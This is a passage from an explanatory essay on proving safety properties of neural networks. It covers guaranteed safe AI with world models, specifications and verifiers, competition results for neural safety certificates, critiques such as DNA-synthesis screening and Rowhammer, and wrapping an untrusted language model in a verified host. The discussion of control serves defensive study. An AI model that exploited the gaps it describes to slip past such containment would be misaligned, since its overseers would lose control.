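Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of such proofs and tried them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the network, and a more accurate understanding led to stronger guarantees. But a real network contains many small irregularities that fit no explanation. A short proof has to assume that they all add up in the worst way, even if they mostly cancel out. Gross and colleagues consider this a key obstacle to larger proofs. A language model contains far more of these irregularities than a network that picks the largest of four numbers.

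### Guarding a network that nobody understands

The designer can also leave the network unexplained and prove something about a smaller component that limits what it can do, as the filter around the chess engine did. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, proposed a general version of this for systems that act in the physical world, which they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

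- a world model, which describes mathematically how actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system's actions meet the specification according to the world model

The guarantee may limit the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. As in proof-carrying code, the supplier of an action and its proof does not have to be trusted, so an AI system can supply both.

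Small examples of this approach already exist. In one group of tasks in the 2025 competition, a network acts as a safety certificate for a controller. The network classifies the state of a machine, described by two to six numbers, as safe or unsafe. A tool must prove that no state classified as safe breaks the safety rules, and that the controller always moves the machine from one such state to another. "The machine is in a state classified as safe" is then an invariant. Each time step preserves it, as each pass through a loop preserves a loop invariant. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 tasks, and half of the certificates were faulty.

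In another group of 80 tasks, the question is whether a controller keeps a simulated drone stable. α,β-CROWN settled all of them and proved stability in 68. But the simulated drone is a small neural network trained to approximate how a drone moves, so the proofs only show that the controller stabilizes the approximation. They don't guarantee that it stabilizes a real drone that behaves differently, for example in a strong wind.

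### Is the world model good enough?

Critics of these plans argue that the dangers people worry about most are too complex for any world model we could build soon. One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. To prove that it will never make anything harmful, someone would have to predict what any sequence could do inside a human body. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one of the simplest living cells. A human body has trillions of far more complicated cells. Even a perfect simulation would have to start from detailed measurements of a particular body.

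Supporters reply that the manufacturer could prove a narrower claim, that the machine refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens. Proving this involves comparing texts and requires no model of the human body. The reply is sound, and such a proof would make some attacks harder. But it would cover only sequences on the list, not all harmful ones, so it would offer no protection against a new pathogen that a capable AI system might design.

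Sometimes no useful substitute is available. Suppose a chatbot must never mislead anyone. A genuine photograph with an accurate caption can still mislead people if someone posts it in the wrong context, so checking the chatbot's output alone cannot guarantee that no one will be misled.

Critics also point out that the physical world can break a model that seemed exact. In the usual model, memory is a grid of separate bits, but in some chips, repeatedly reading one row changes bits in the next. Attackers have used this effect, called Rowhammer, to get around protections that were correct according to that model. Supporters conclude instead that engineers should also model the electronics and prove that the chip behaves like separate bits. That would close this gap, but the proof would then depend on the model of the electronics.

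Settling for a probabilistic prediction helps less than it seems to. A one percent chance of making a dangerous virus is far too high, and a much lower figure is only as reliable as the model used to calculate it. If an attacker looks for situations where that model is wrong, failures will be more common than it predicts.

A proof covers a particular design, so users also have to know that the machine they are using follows that design. The owner of a network can check this by comparing every parameter with the verified copy, but somebody who uses the network over the internet can't. Supporters propose tamper-resistant hardware that would confirm which program is running, but users would then have to trust the hardware.

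A system can have a safety property that a given proof system cannot prove. For example, `spite` never calls delete, but the proof system it was built around cannot prove this. Some supporters claim that Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a proof of every safety property a system really has, but the theorem guarantees a proof only for statements that hold in every mathematical structure satisfying the axioms. Their claim is true for one pass through a network with finitely many possible inputs, because a record of the network's output on every input would be a proof. For a language model, that record would be far too long to produce.

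### When is a trained system analyzable?

A trained system is analyzable if somebody can, with acceptable effort, prove that the properties they care about hold for every input it may receive, and produce a certificate that a small checker can verify. High test scores are not enough, and a convincing explanation of how the network works is not enough unless it leads to a proof.

The ACAS Xu networks nearly meet this standard. Their proofs cover whole ranges of situations and take minutes at most, though the competition doesn't yet require certificates for them. VGGNet16 is not analyzable as an image classifier, because the proofs cover only images close to a few photographs. The program for adding binary numbers easily meets the standard, even though it came from a network.

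No current language model qualifies if the property is that its answers are true or harmless, but a larger system that contains the model can qualify for narrower properties. For example, `host` runs any program it receives without ever calling delete, and that program could be a language model.

When a self-improving system retrains the network, every parameter can change, so a proof about the old network generally does not apply to the new one unless the change is small enough to stay within a proven margin, as in Scrivens's method. The proof about `host` does not depend on the parameters, so it remains valid however often the system retrains the network.
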